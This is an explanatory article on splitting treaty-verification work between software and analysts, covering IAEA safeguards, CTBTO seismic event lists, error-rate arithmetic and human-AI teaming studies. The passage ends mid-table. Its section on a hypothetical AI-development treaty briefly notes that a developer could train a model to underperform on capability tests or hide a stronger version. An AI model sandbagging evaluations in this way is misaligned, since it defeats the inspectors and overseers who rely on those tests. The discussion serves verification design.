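# Dividing work between automated analysis and human analysts in treaty verification

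## What treaty verifiers do and where automated analysis enters

Treaty verifiers check whether states comply with arms control and non-proliferation agreements. They measure nuclear material, film inside facilities, record ground tremors, buy satellite photographs and read what states publish about themselves. They collect more than their analysts can examine item by item, so they use software to filter, rank and sometimes interpret part of it.

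In algorithm-human fusion, software and analysts each do part of one analysis and combine their results. (Engineers also use "fusion" in a different sense, for merging data from several sensors.) The software, the analysts and the procedure that links them form a combined system, which should be judged by its joint result, because even an excellent detector doesn't help if nobody has time to review its alerts.

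### Who monitors and who judges

Monitoring means collecting and analysing data on what a state is doing. A compliance finding is a judgement by an authorised body or government on whether that conduct complies with the treaty. Monitoring can establish that lorries drove up to a tunnel, but whether this broke an agreement depends on what the agreement requires, how the state explains the lorries and who has the authority to decide. Three regimes divide this work differently, and none gives software a part in the compliance finding.

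Nuclear safeguards are the largest of the three. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Treaty Verification* (2025) defines them as technical measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) independently verifies that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or material. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the declaration. Many also accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

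Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked the Director General to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct (IAEA 2013). An inspector checks correctness by comparing a list with what is in the building, but checking completeness means searching for unlisted things that could be anywhere in the country. The change matters for automation because this search has no natural end. The search is also the main reason safeguards analysts now work with satellite images and published text as well as accounts and seals.

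The IAEA's staff, called the Secretariat, do the monitoring. A State evaluation group, a team with the expertise to assess all the information on one state, plans the year's checks and evaluates the results. The Secretariat then draws an annual safeguards conclusion for that state. The strongest, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The EU (2026) told the Board in June that the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with the same two instruments in force.

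A safeguards conclusion is a technical statement. If the Secretariat believes that a state may have broken its agreement, the Director General reports to the 35-member Board, which makes the compliance finding. In the recent case of Iran, the Board requested a comprehensive assessment "based on all information available", and the Secretariat supplied it in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). The Secretariat reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for nuclear material at three undeclared locations. The Board then found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A year later, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States brought a further resolution. Their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), recalled what "this body [the Board] determined". The new resolution received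 21 votes for and 3 against, with 10 abstentions (IAEA, 2026).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates the roles more sharply. It has not entered into force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radionuclide stations. Its data centre publishes lists of events, which software drafts and analysts correct. The treaty leaves states, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Governments with their own seismologists and intelligence services may read the same list and disagree. Once the treaty is in force, a state will be able to request an on-site inspection, which will need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council.

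Bilateral arms control has no common secretariat. Each party watches the other with satellites and other intelligence systems, which the treaties call national technical means, and sometimes also through inspections and data exchanges. Each government therefore both monitors the other and judges whether it is complying. In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by testing a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it. The United States kept much of its evidence secret, so outsiders could do little to check the analysis behind the charge. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

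### One observation, from collection to the Board

A case from Isfahan, in central Iran, shows where verifiers can use software. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors lost access to them. The IAEA (2026) reported that on 6 February 2026 it told Iran it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex. Iran had stored uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in the complex, some of it enriched up to 20 per cent and some up to 60 per cent. Weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent, and enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

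Before a commercial satellite collects any data, someone decides where to look. For many countries, the IAEA makes such decisions through acquisition path analysis, a study of the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the method. Staff estimate how long each route would take and classify it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Short routes and sensitive material get higher detection goals, which lead to more inspections and more analysis at headquarters. New IT tools help staff apply the method consistently, but the evaluation group chooses the measures and senior managers approve the plan, so people decide much of what the software receives.

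Filtering comes next, and software does more here than in any other step. A program can discard cloudy images, align a new photograph with an old one and mark what has changed. Other programs pick out movement in surveillance footage or group seismic signals into candidate events. These programs produce alerts, which are items marked for an analyst's attention.

Interpretation is harder to automate. Software can label shapes as lorries and count them from week to week, but this doesn't show what the lorries are carrying. Traffic at a tunnel entrance might mean that workers are moving canisters of uranium or pouring concrete, or that guards are changing shifts. An analyst has to weigh these explanations against what is known about the site.

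Then the analyst looks for corroboration in earlier images, the state's declarations, samples, seals and, best of all, a visit. Programs can retrieve and compare documents at this stage, but they cannot get inspectors into a site. The IAEA asked Iran to let inspectors examine the relevant parts of the complex and verify the material. In its June resolution, the Board noted with grave concern that the IAEA had lacked access to Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities by November. Nor had they seen a separate enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before. Analysis could go no further without access, whether software or a person had first noticed the vehicles.

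### The workload

The IAEA reports on its work each year in the Safeguards Implementation Report and publishes the main results as a Safeguards Statement. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the statement by the Egyptian news site El Balad, gives the 2025 figures. The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states, carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and drew conclusions for 179 of the states. It drew none for the other eleven, and the same number of states still have an outdated protocol for small quantities of material, which gives the IAEA too few rights to check anything. Elsewhere, the IAEA counts 191 states with agreements in force. The additional state is probably North Korea, which has an agreement but admits no inspectors.

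The IAEA reported more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations for 2024. These figures are too rounded to establish a trend over a single year, but they don't suggest that inspections are growing with the number of sites. The IAEA does not plan for such growth either. When it revised its inspection plans for 45 states, almost all of them got the same number of expected field activities or fewer, because the Department of Safeguards had to stay within its existing resources. The IAEA said advanced technology and better randomisation of inspections were the key to making this work. In World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint*, Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, described the operating environment as more "financially strained than ever before".

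The workload differs by type of data. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's counts for 2025, from a video the agency showed at the symposium in November 2026: nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and nearly 1,000 samples. A small team can open every satellite image, since there are only about eleven per working day, but it takes work to search the large area each one covers and compare it with older images.

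If each surveillance camera took one picture every ten minutes, the cameras would together produce about 74 million pictures a year. A reviewer who gave each picture one second would need more than 20,000 hours, or close to twelve years of full-time work, and nearly all the pictures would show an undisturbed room. Surveillance review therefore needed software early, while the case for software in satellite analysis rests more on how much ground an analyst can cover. The IAEA is also moving more of its monitoring off site. In the year to June 2025 it approved the routine remote transmission of data from reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and in October 2025 it told the United Nations that it was developing artificial intelligence applications for safeguards (IAEA, 2025).

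### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Most filtering software gives each item a score and raises an alert when the score passes a set value, called the alert threshold. A false alarm is an alert on an item that is not of interest, and a miss is an item of interest that raises no alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The counts below are invented, for a set of 10,000 items of which 10 are of interest.

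| Outcome | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Of interest, alert | 8 | 9 |
| Of interest, no alert (miss) | 2 | 1 |
| Not of interest, alert (false alarm) | 500 | 1,500 |
| Not of interest, no alert | 9,490 | 8,490 |
| Alerts for analysts to open | 508 | 1,509 |

At the higher threshold the software catches 80 per cent of the items of interest and raises false alarms on only 5 per cent of the rest. That sounds respectable, yet just 8 of the 508 alerts are real, about one in 64. The cause is the base rate, the share of all items that really are of interest, which here is one in a thousand. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of interesting items that the software marks and *f* the share of uninteresting items that it marks, then

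share of alerts that are real = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.001, precision is 1.6 per cent. If the base rate rises to one in ten and the software stays the same, precision rises to 64 per cent. A vendor who tests a tool on a collection half full of violations will therefore report much higher precision than verifiers will see in use. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.9 per cent of items correctly at the original base rate of 0.001.

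The filter is still worth having. At two minutes an item, an analyst would need about 333 hours to review every item but only 17 to review the alerts. However, the two items the filter missed are among the 9,492 that nobody plans to open. Using the lower threshold would catch one of them but produce 1,001 more alerts.

### How verification differs from other screening

Banks that look for fraud and hospitals that look for tumours also work with low base rates, but they usually learn in time whether they were right, because a customer complains about a payment or a patient falls ill. They can then count their misses and adjust their software. Verifiers may wait decades to find out, or never find out. After years of work by specialists, the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at three locations, but it could not determine whether the material was still outside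 safeguards, Grossi said in 2025 in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. Software developers therefore have very few labelled examples of violations for training or scoring a program, and they cannot assume that an item nobody questioned was innocent.

Checking a random sample of unmarked items gives limited protection against misses. In the example above, an analyst who checked 500 of them would have about a one in ten chance of finding at least one of the two misses.

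Unlike in medical imaging, the inspected party may also be trying to defeat the analysis. A state can clean a site before inspectors arrive, as the IAEA believes Iran did, and a state that learns which changes raise an alert can arrange its work to avoid them. Error rates measured on routine footage, where nobody is hiding anything, may therefore be a poor measure of how well the software detects a violation that a state is trying to hide, which is why verifiers installed it.

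Missing data is also ambiguous. The IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025 because wartime conditions outside Ukraine's control kept it from verifying some declared material, but it found no indication of a proliferation concern there. In Iran, the government refused access, and the IAEA treated the gap itself as a concern. A program that scores gaps in the record would have trouble telling these cases apart without the political facts.

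Both kinds of error can have very serious consequences, and Iraq provides an example of each. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret enrichment programme in a country whose declared material the IAEA had been checking for years. The discovery was one of the shocks that led the Board to demand completeness. In 2002 the American government presented Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of a revived programme. The IAEA found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, but the invasion went ahead in 2003, and American investigators later found no revived programme.

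False alarms burden analysts more than misses do. Analysts handle hundreds of false alarms every week, so they have good reason to ask for a higher threshold. A miss adds no work and may never be discovered. Where the software is almost always right when it flags nothing, analysts can easily become over-reliant, accepting its output without the checking it needs.

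## Deciding which steps go to the machine, the analyst or both

A verifier who wants to divide the work has to break it into steps and decide on each one separately. "Satellite analysis", for example, is too broad for a single decision about automation, because it covers jobs as different as discarding cloudy pictures and working out why lorries are parked at a tunnel.

### Listing the steps

The list works best as a set of questions, each with a definite input and answer. For the traffic at Isfahan, the questions might be: Does cloud hide the site in this picture? What has changed since the last picture? Which of the changes are vehicles? What were the vehicles doing? Does other evidence support that explanation? Should the IAEA ask the state about it?

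The verifier notes beside each question how many items arrive in a month, how long one takes, who handles it now and what happens after a wrong answer. For example, nobody reopens a picture that a filter wrongly discards, while one that an analyst misreads stays in a file that a colleague may reread.

Some steps need splitting further. For example, deciding whether traffic is suspicious involves both counting lorries and judging motive. Software can do the counting and people can check it, but almost no checked answers exist for judgements about motive.

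### Six criteria

Legal authority comes first because it can be enough to decide who does a step. The Board's finding of non-compliance, for example, must be made by people however good the software becomes. The law can also restrict earlier steps. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports that a 2022 study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advised agencies to take account of existing legal authorisations when adopting machine learning.

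The usual reason for automating is volume, which should be measured by the amount of work rather than the number of files. Satellite images are few, but they take enough work to justify automation, as surveillance footage does. Analysts who decline to use AI also risk breaching their own professional standard of comprehensive coverage, according to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study that British intelligence bodies commissioned from the Turing Institute.

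Developers train software on one set of checked examples and test it on another. Because known violations are so scarce, it helps to give the software a question for which ordinary operations supply examples, such as whether anything has moved in a room, rather than whether an event is a diversion. Where checked examples are missing, a cautious rule is to let software add items to the analyst's review list but not remove any.

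The harm from a miss or a false alarm depends on where in the process it happens. Early on, a false alarm takes two minutes of an analyst's time, while a miss may never be corrected. Near the end, a false alarm could lead to a public accusation against a government. Early steps should therefore pass an item along on slight evidence, and late steps should require agreement between independent sources.

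The risk of deception is a reason to avoid any fixed rule that a state could learn. A program that applies the same threshold every day is easier to study than a human analyst, though analysts can also be fooled by camouflage or by work timed to avoid a satellite pass. Verifiers can keep the program's settings secret and have analysts check a random selection of the items it discards.

Secrecy conflicts with the last criterion, the need to explain the result to another state. A government accused because of a software score will ask how the software works. Inspectors can avoid much of this difficulty by using software to find evidence that is persuasive on its own, such as a dated photograph or a laboratory result. The accused state can then examine the photograph, while the filter that found it needs to satisfy the verifier's own auditors.

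The table applies these criteria to the satellite inquiry.

| Step | What decides it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pictures hidden by cloud | Many checked examples; another picture soon follows | Software, with spot checks |
| Mark changes since the last picture | Large area to search | Software marks, analyst reads |
| Explain the changes | Few checked examples; scope for deception | Analyst; software may suggest alternatives |
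| Find supporting documents | Volume of text | Software retrieves, analyst reads the originals |
| Ask the state for an explanation | Legal authority; need to explain | People |

A machine that suggests alternatives has a more limited role than one that chooses between them. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) gave AI methods the more limited role in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, where they support analysts weighing competing hypotheses about incomplete or conflicting information.

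### Four arrangements for a shared step

When software and an analyst both handle a step, the result depends on which works first and whose answer is final. The next table shows the results of four arrangements for 10,000 items, 10 of them of interest. As in the earlier example, the software catches 80 per cent of the interesting items and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest. The analyst catches 90 per cent and raises false alarms on 2 per cent. The figures are invented and assume the software and analyst make mistakes independently.

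| Arrangement | Readings by people | Found, of 10 | False alarms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software filters, analyst reads the alerts | 508 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Analyst reads everything, software checks, either can raise an item | 10,000 | 9.8 | 689 |
| Both read everything, a third person settles differences | 10,682 | 9.5 | 24 |
| Software drafts, analyst approves without looking | 0 | 8.0 | 500 |

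Filtering cuts the reading by about 95 per cent, and reviewing surveillance footage is impractical without it. But the software and the analyst must both recognise an item of interest, so the combined system finds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of such items, fewer than either would find alone. A better analyst cannot recover the items the filter discards, because the analyst never sees them.

If the analyst reads first and the software then checks, an interesting item is missed only when both overlook it, which happens to 2 per cent of such items. This arrangement produces 689 false alarms and saves no labour. The analyst may also be reluctant to change a recorded answer. An analyst who rejected every correction from the software would still find 9 of the 10 interesting items, but the check would have added nothing. The arrangement suits steps where there are few items and a miss would be serious,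 such as a second search of images of a sensitive site.

Having the software and the analyst read independently, with a third person resolving disagreements, keeps both kinds of error low but takes the most work. In the example, the third person receives 682 disagreements, of which fewer than three concern real items, and may start to dismiss them by habit. The third person also never sees the errors that the software and the analyst share.

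Shared errors are hard to rule out. An analyst who trained on the same image library as the software may overlook the same camouflage, and seeing the software's answer first makes shared errors more likely. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites earlier research in which social influence made people's estimates less diverse and could make groups less accurate, and it applies the same reasoning to correlated human and machine errors. The analyst should therefore record an answer before seeing the software's.

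When the software drafts and the analyst approves, the result depends almost entirely on how thoroughly the analyst checks the draft. In the table, the analyst approves everything unread, so all the software's errors remain. An analyst who redid every item would find 9 of the 10, with about 200 false alarms, but the draft would have saved no time. The arrangement is worthwhile where checking an answer is much quicker than producing it, as with a translation printed beside the original. The test-ban data centre uses it for lists of seismic events.

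Overall accuracy is as misleading for ranking these arrangements as it is for judging a single filter. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, compare requiring a yes from both human and machine with accepting a yes from either. They show that requiring both can be more accurate than the human alone when the base rate is low, because it cuts false alarms. In the example, filtering, which requires both to say yes, classifies 99.9 per cent of items correctly, compared with 93 per cent when either can raise an item. But filtering misses 2.8 of the 10 interesting items, while the other arrangement misses 0.2.

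### Whether combinations beat the better of the two

Invented error rates can illustrate how an arrangement works, but finding out how people behave in one requires experiments. The oldest relevant research compared experts with simple formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, and found that formulas did at least as well as experts in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

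Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find such exceptions too often, and each mistaken exception reduces accuracy.

More recent experiments let people see a machine's answer before they decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. The review reports differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores, so a g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard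 deviation apart.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27). There was a gain of 0.19 in tasks where people created something, but it could be due to chance.

Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were the stronger of the two (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One experiment used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at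 a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI working alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and people audited 30 papers at each stage, so the agreement with the earlier review is a stronger reason for confidence than the number of papers.

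Results varied widely between experiments, so both averages are poor predictors for any one system. Campagner and his co-authors give a more useful test, which verifiers could run on their own records, using only the items on which human and machine at first disagree. If the human never departs from an answer on which both agree, the combination beats the machine exactly when the human is right more often than wrong in overruling it, and beats the human exactly when the human is right more often than wrong in switching to the machine's answer.

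They applied the test to seven sets of clinical decisions. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the software's answer and then decided. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Clinical task | Clinicians alone | Software alone | Clinicians with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 |
| Bleeding risk, from endoscopy video | 73 | 83 | 78 |
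| Inflamed lesions, from capsule endoscopy | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 |

The combination won in the three tasks where clinicians started ahead and lost in the four where the software did. The knee scans show why: when radiologists held to their own answer against the software, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. With the colorectal lesions, clinicians who did the same were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Five of the seven sets used simulated software, and the largest gain, on spinal X-rays, is based on only 288 decisions, so the pattern is suggestive at most, but it matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found across far more experiments.

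People and AI together can still outperform either alone when people can better judge whether the AI is right. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every version of the AI was right 66 per cent of the time, but the versions differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants using versions that separated them better were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's. A verifier buying a tool should therefore ask about its accuracy when its stated confidence is high, as well as its overall accuracy.

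*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found tentative evidence that results were better when participants learned whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants had this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Verifiers would have to supply such feedback artificially, for example by placing known items of interest in the workflow as seeded tests.

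*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a clear success in a stock-ordering experiment. People advised by both a standard ordering algorithm and a language model scored about 10 per cent higher than the algorithm paired with only a person or only the language model, whichever did better. Unlike most verifiers, though, a shopkeeper finds out within days whether a decision was wrong.

In treaty verification, the law reserves some steps to people. For those steps, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and the evidence favours giving them software. For other steps, people working with software should be compared with whichever of the two does better alone. These results may not carry over fully, because both reviews leave out tasks that either people or software could not do alone, such as reading 74 million surveillance pictures, which people could not do without software.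 Neither review looks separately at tasks in which one item in a thousand is of interest, or in which somebody is trying to hide it.

Almost all the experiments in the 2024 review had the AI advise on a whole decision that a person then made. Only three divided the task beforehand, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, since those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways as well. It is still the best direct evidence for listing the steps and assigning them separately.

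### How much to delegate

Safeguards specialists were debating this before generative AI arrived. In *Analysts versus Algorithms?*, a 2018 talk at the IAEA's safeguards symposium, Hobbs and Moran called the trend towards automation "innovative and necessary". They also expected safeguards work with open sources (published information) to depend heavily on analysts' judgement "for the foreseeable future at least". In *Fusing algorithms and analysts* (2018), an article with a third author, they warned that replacing analysts at every stage from collection to synthesis could make open-source intelligence less useful. They wanted designers to build systems around the strengths and weaknesses of both analysts and algorithms. Because their argument was conceptual, it gives designers a reason to divide the work but doesn't establish where to divide it for a given tool.

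The IAEA's Department of Safeguards considered this question in January 2025, when it brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for three days. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA's summary of the meeting, says that AI was already helping staff find relevant open-source information and review surveillance footage, but that it "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The experts advised the department to start small, prefer simple models for well-defined tasks, and keep validating the models' output. The summary does not bind the IAEA, but the department said it would use the meeting's results in its internal AI policies.

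The Turing Institute's researchers consulted people who would use the tools. In the 2022 study, according to UKAuthority, they saw the main benefit as sorting and prioritising data, and found that how analysts use a tool's output depends heavily on the context they work in. They recommended involving analysts in building and testing prototypes. For the 2024 study, Hughes and colleagues interviewed British officials and ran an exercise with senior decision-makers. These officials had more confidence in AI that identified events than in AI that explained causes, and they trusted its results more when other sources agreed. Their responses suggest which uses of AI officials will accept, but not how accurate the software is.

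There is, however, a case for delegating more to the machine. If people make a stronger machine's results worse, as the −0.54 in the 2024 review implies, then having an analyst sign off on every result may look responsible but add errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that where AI is already stronger at decisions that can be checked, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

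That argument depends mainly on whether verifiers can check the machine's performance. They can check whether a program recognises cloud, reads the number on a seal or notices that a cask has moved. If it does these things better than people on realistic tests, an analyst should stop approving each result and review random samples instead. Verifiers cannot check in the same way whether a program correctly infers why a government built a tunnel, because they have too few cases where the answer is known, so no measurement shows whether the machine or the analyst is better at it. The reason to keep an analyst in charge of such a step is that the analyst can be held accountable and can argue the case before other states.

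### The workshop's claims and the models of late 2026

AI has changed a good deal since January 2025, and some of the workshop's statements hold up better than others. Public evidence on how the newest models perform in safeguards work is lacking. The *AutoAnalysis* project is a rough parallel, since its agents searched a large body of documents for relevant ones and extracted facts, much as an open-source analyst does. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, screened 15,495 records and passed 2,403 to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, which read those papers, kept 420 and extracted their statistics.

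A manager dividing up work needs to know the error rate on each step, whether or not the software's work counts as reasoning. The workshop summary's statement that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" is out of date as a guide to what software can do. GPT-6 Astra had to work out each experiment's design, decide which groups were comparable and sometimes derive a standard deviation from other figures.

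The summary also describes hallucinations, plausible but false answers, as "currently an inevitable feature" of generative AI. When Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a rival company, checked the statistics from 30 of the papers field by field, it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. This is encouraging, but finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with an error rate as high as one paper in ten. *AutoAnalysis* also cautions that models from different families may make similar errors. A person should therefore still trace any important claim back to its source. The audit gives even less assurance that the screening agent kept all the relevant records, since the agent discarded more than 13,000 and the check covered 30 decisions.

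A current language model can list rival explanations and the evidence that would separate them, so the workshop's claim that AI does not distinguish cause from correlation is now too strong. The claim still holds for a program trained only to recognise lorries. Nobody has shown that a language model ranks such explanations reliably in a safeguards case, and a well-argued wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation.

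The statement about data also needs amending. The workshop's experts themselves noted that pre-trained models can give useful results with few labelled examples. This makes training easier but not testing, because a verifier still needs known violations, real or staged, to find out what the model misses. Opacity also remains a problem, because a model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Inspectors who confront a state should therefore rely on the underlying evidence.

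Finally, the claim that AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions confuses ability with permission. A late-2026 model could draft a recommendation. The decision stays with people because of the IAEA's legal mandate and because somebody has to answer to member states for it, and a better model changes neither. The claim that AI cannot replace analysts, by contrast, is partly a forecast, and it may already be wrong for some of an analyst's daily tasks.

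### An agreement limiting AI development

The criteria also apply to a hypothetical treaty limiting AI development. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They propose a new organisation that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing, with inspectors to follow up anomalies. They also point to a basic difference from older treaties, which is that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than check whether a substance is present as chemical inspectors do.

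Some of the work would still concern physical objects. Counting chips, locating data centres and comparing their power use with declarations all produce large volumes of data, and routine operation would supply checked examples. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses each of 24 IAEA tools for uses of this kind. Software could filter the readings, and inspectors could show another state a meter or a row of processors. A developer could still deceive inspectors, for instance by splitting one large training run across several sites.

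It is much harder to decide whether software or analysts should judge a model's capabilities. Automation suits the volume of testing, since software can put thousands of questions to a model and mark the answers. But there is no agreed set of dangerous and safe models, and evaluators could not wait for a disaster to show which models are dangerous. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests or hold back a stronger version. Explaining the result would be awkward too, because publishing the tests would let developers prepare for them, and publishing the answers might spread dangerous knowledge.

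These features suggest that software and specialists should assess the model independently. Software would run the standard tests, specialists would probe the model without seeing the scores, and a panel would settle differences. Whatever body the states authorised would still decide whether a capability is too dangerous to permit. The states could replace much of that judgement with measurement by writing a numerical threshold into the treaty, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the threshold would need frequent revision. Independence would also be harder to secure than in nuclear work, since the model that marks the answers might come from a company under inspection.

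The Uppsala proposal is most automated in how it triggers inspections. Under older treaties a state has to demand a challenge inspection, and states rarely do so when the suspect has a powerful protector. Under the proposal, an unusual pattern of computing would therefore trigger an inspection automatically. If the organisation took one reading a week from each of 1,000 data centres, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would send inspectors on 520 needless visits a year, about a sixth of the IAEA's total field activities.

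An analyst who screened the machine's alerts before inspectors were sent would prevent most visits prompted by false alarms, but governments could then put pressure on the analyst. The treaty could limit that pressure by listing the innocent explanations an analyst may accept, such as declared maintenance, and requiring a written reason for every alert that does not lead to a visit.

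## How analysts correct the automatic event list at the test-ban data centre

The International Data Centre in Vienna, part of the preparatory organisation for the test-ban treaty (CTBTO), has the longest public record of software and analysts sharing the work of analysis. Since 2000 its software has drafted lists of events for analysts to correct. An event is anything that sends detectable waves through the ground, sea or air, and nearly all are earthquakes. The centre keeps both the drafts and the corrected lists, so researchers can count many of the software's errors, which is possible at few other verification bodies.

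### Three automatic lists in six hours

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified monitoring stations out of 321 planned. The 45 certified primary seismic stations send their recordings continuously, while 110 auxiliary seismic stations send data when the centre asks for it. Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the ocean, and infrasound stations record sound in the air too low in pitch for people to hear.

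When an earthquake's waves reach a station, a program compares the signal's strength over the last few moments with its average over a longer period. A sharp rise counts as a detection. The program then measures when the wave arrived, how strong it was, which direction it came from and its slowness, which indicates how steeply it came up. It also names the phase, meaning the type of wave and the route it took. One earthquake sends out several phases that travel at different speeds, so misnaming a phase can give the wrong distance to the earthquake.

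Another program, Global Association (GA), groups detections from different stations into events. Developers wrote it in the 1990s, and the centre has run it with only minor changes since 2001. GA divides the Earth's surface into cells and, for each cell, looks for combinations of detections that a single event there could have produced. This produces many overlapping candidate events. GA chooses among them using rules that staff find hard to tune because they have so many settings.

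The centre runs this process three times. The first Standard Event List (SEL1) appears one hour after the recordings and uses the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. SEL2 appears after four hours and adds infrasound and some auxiliary recordings. SEL3 appears after six hours with more auxiliary recordings. Each new list can drop events as well as add them, because GA combines a different set of detections each time.

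The early lists also determine which recordings the centre collects from auxiliary stations. The software requests data from the stations that should have picked up the events in SEL1, then those in SEL2. If an event is missing from both lists, the software makes no request for it, which leaves less evidence for finding it later. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) point out in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* that the automatic lists are also the first of the centre's products that would show a suspicious explosion.

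### What the analysts do

Analysts start from SEL3, the automatic event list. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) divides the analysts' work into a first pass, a search for missed events, a review and a quality-control check.

In the first pass, the analyst opens each automatic event, looks at the recordings and deletes the event if it is bogus. GA sometimes joins unrelated signals from distant stations into an earthquake that never happened. It can also split one large earthquake into several events or mix the signals of two earthquakes. The analyst fixes these errors, corrects arrival times and adds signals that the software missed.

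Analysts make many corrections. In *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis*, Alamneh, Qorbani and colleagues counted the changes that analysts made in 2023 to detections from primary seismic arrays (stations with a cluster of sensors).

| Change | Detections in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Corrected the phase name | 117,024 |
| Re-estimated direction and slowness | 79,835 |
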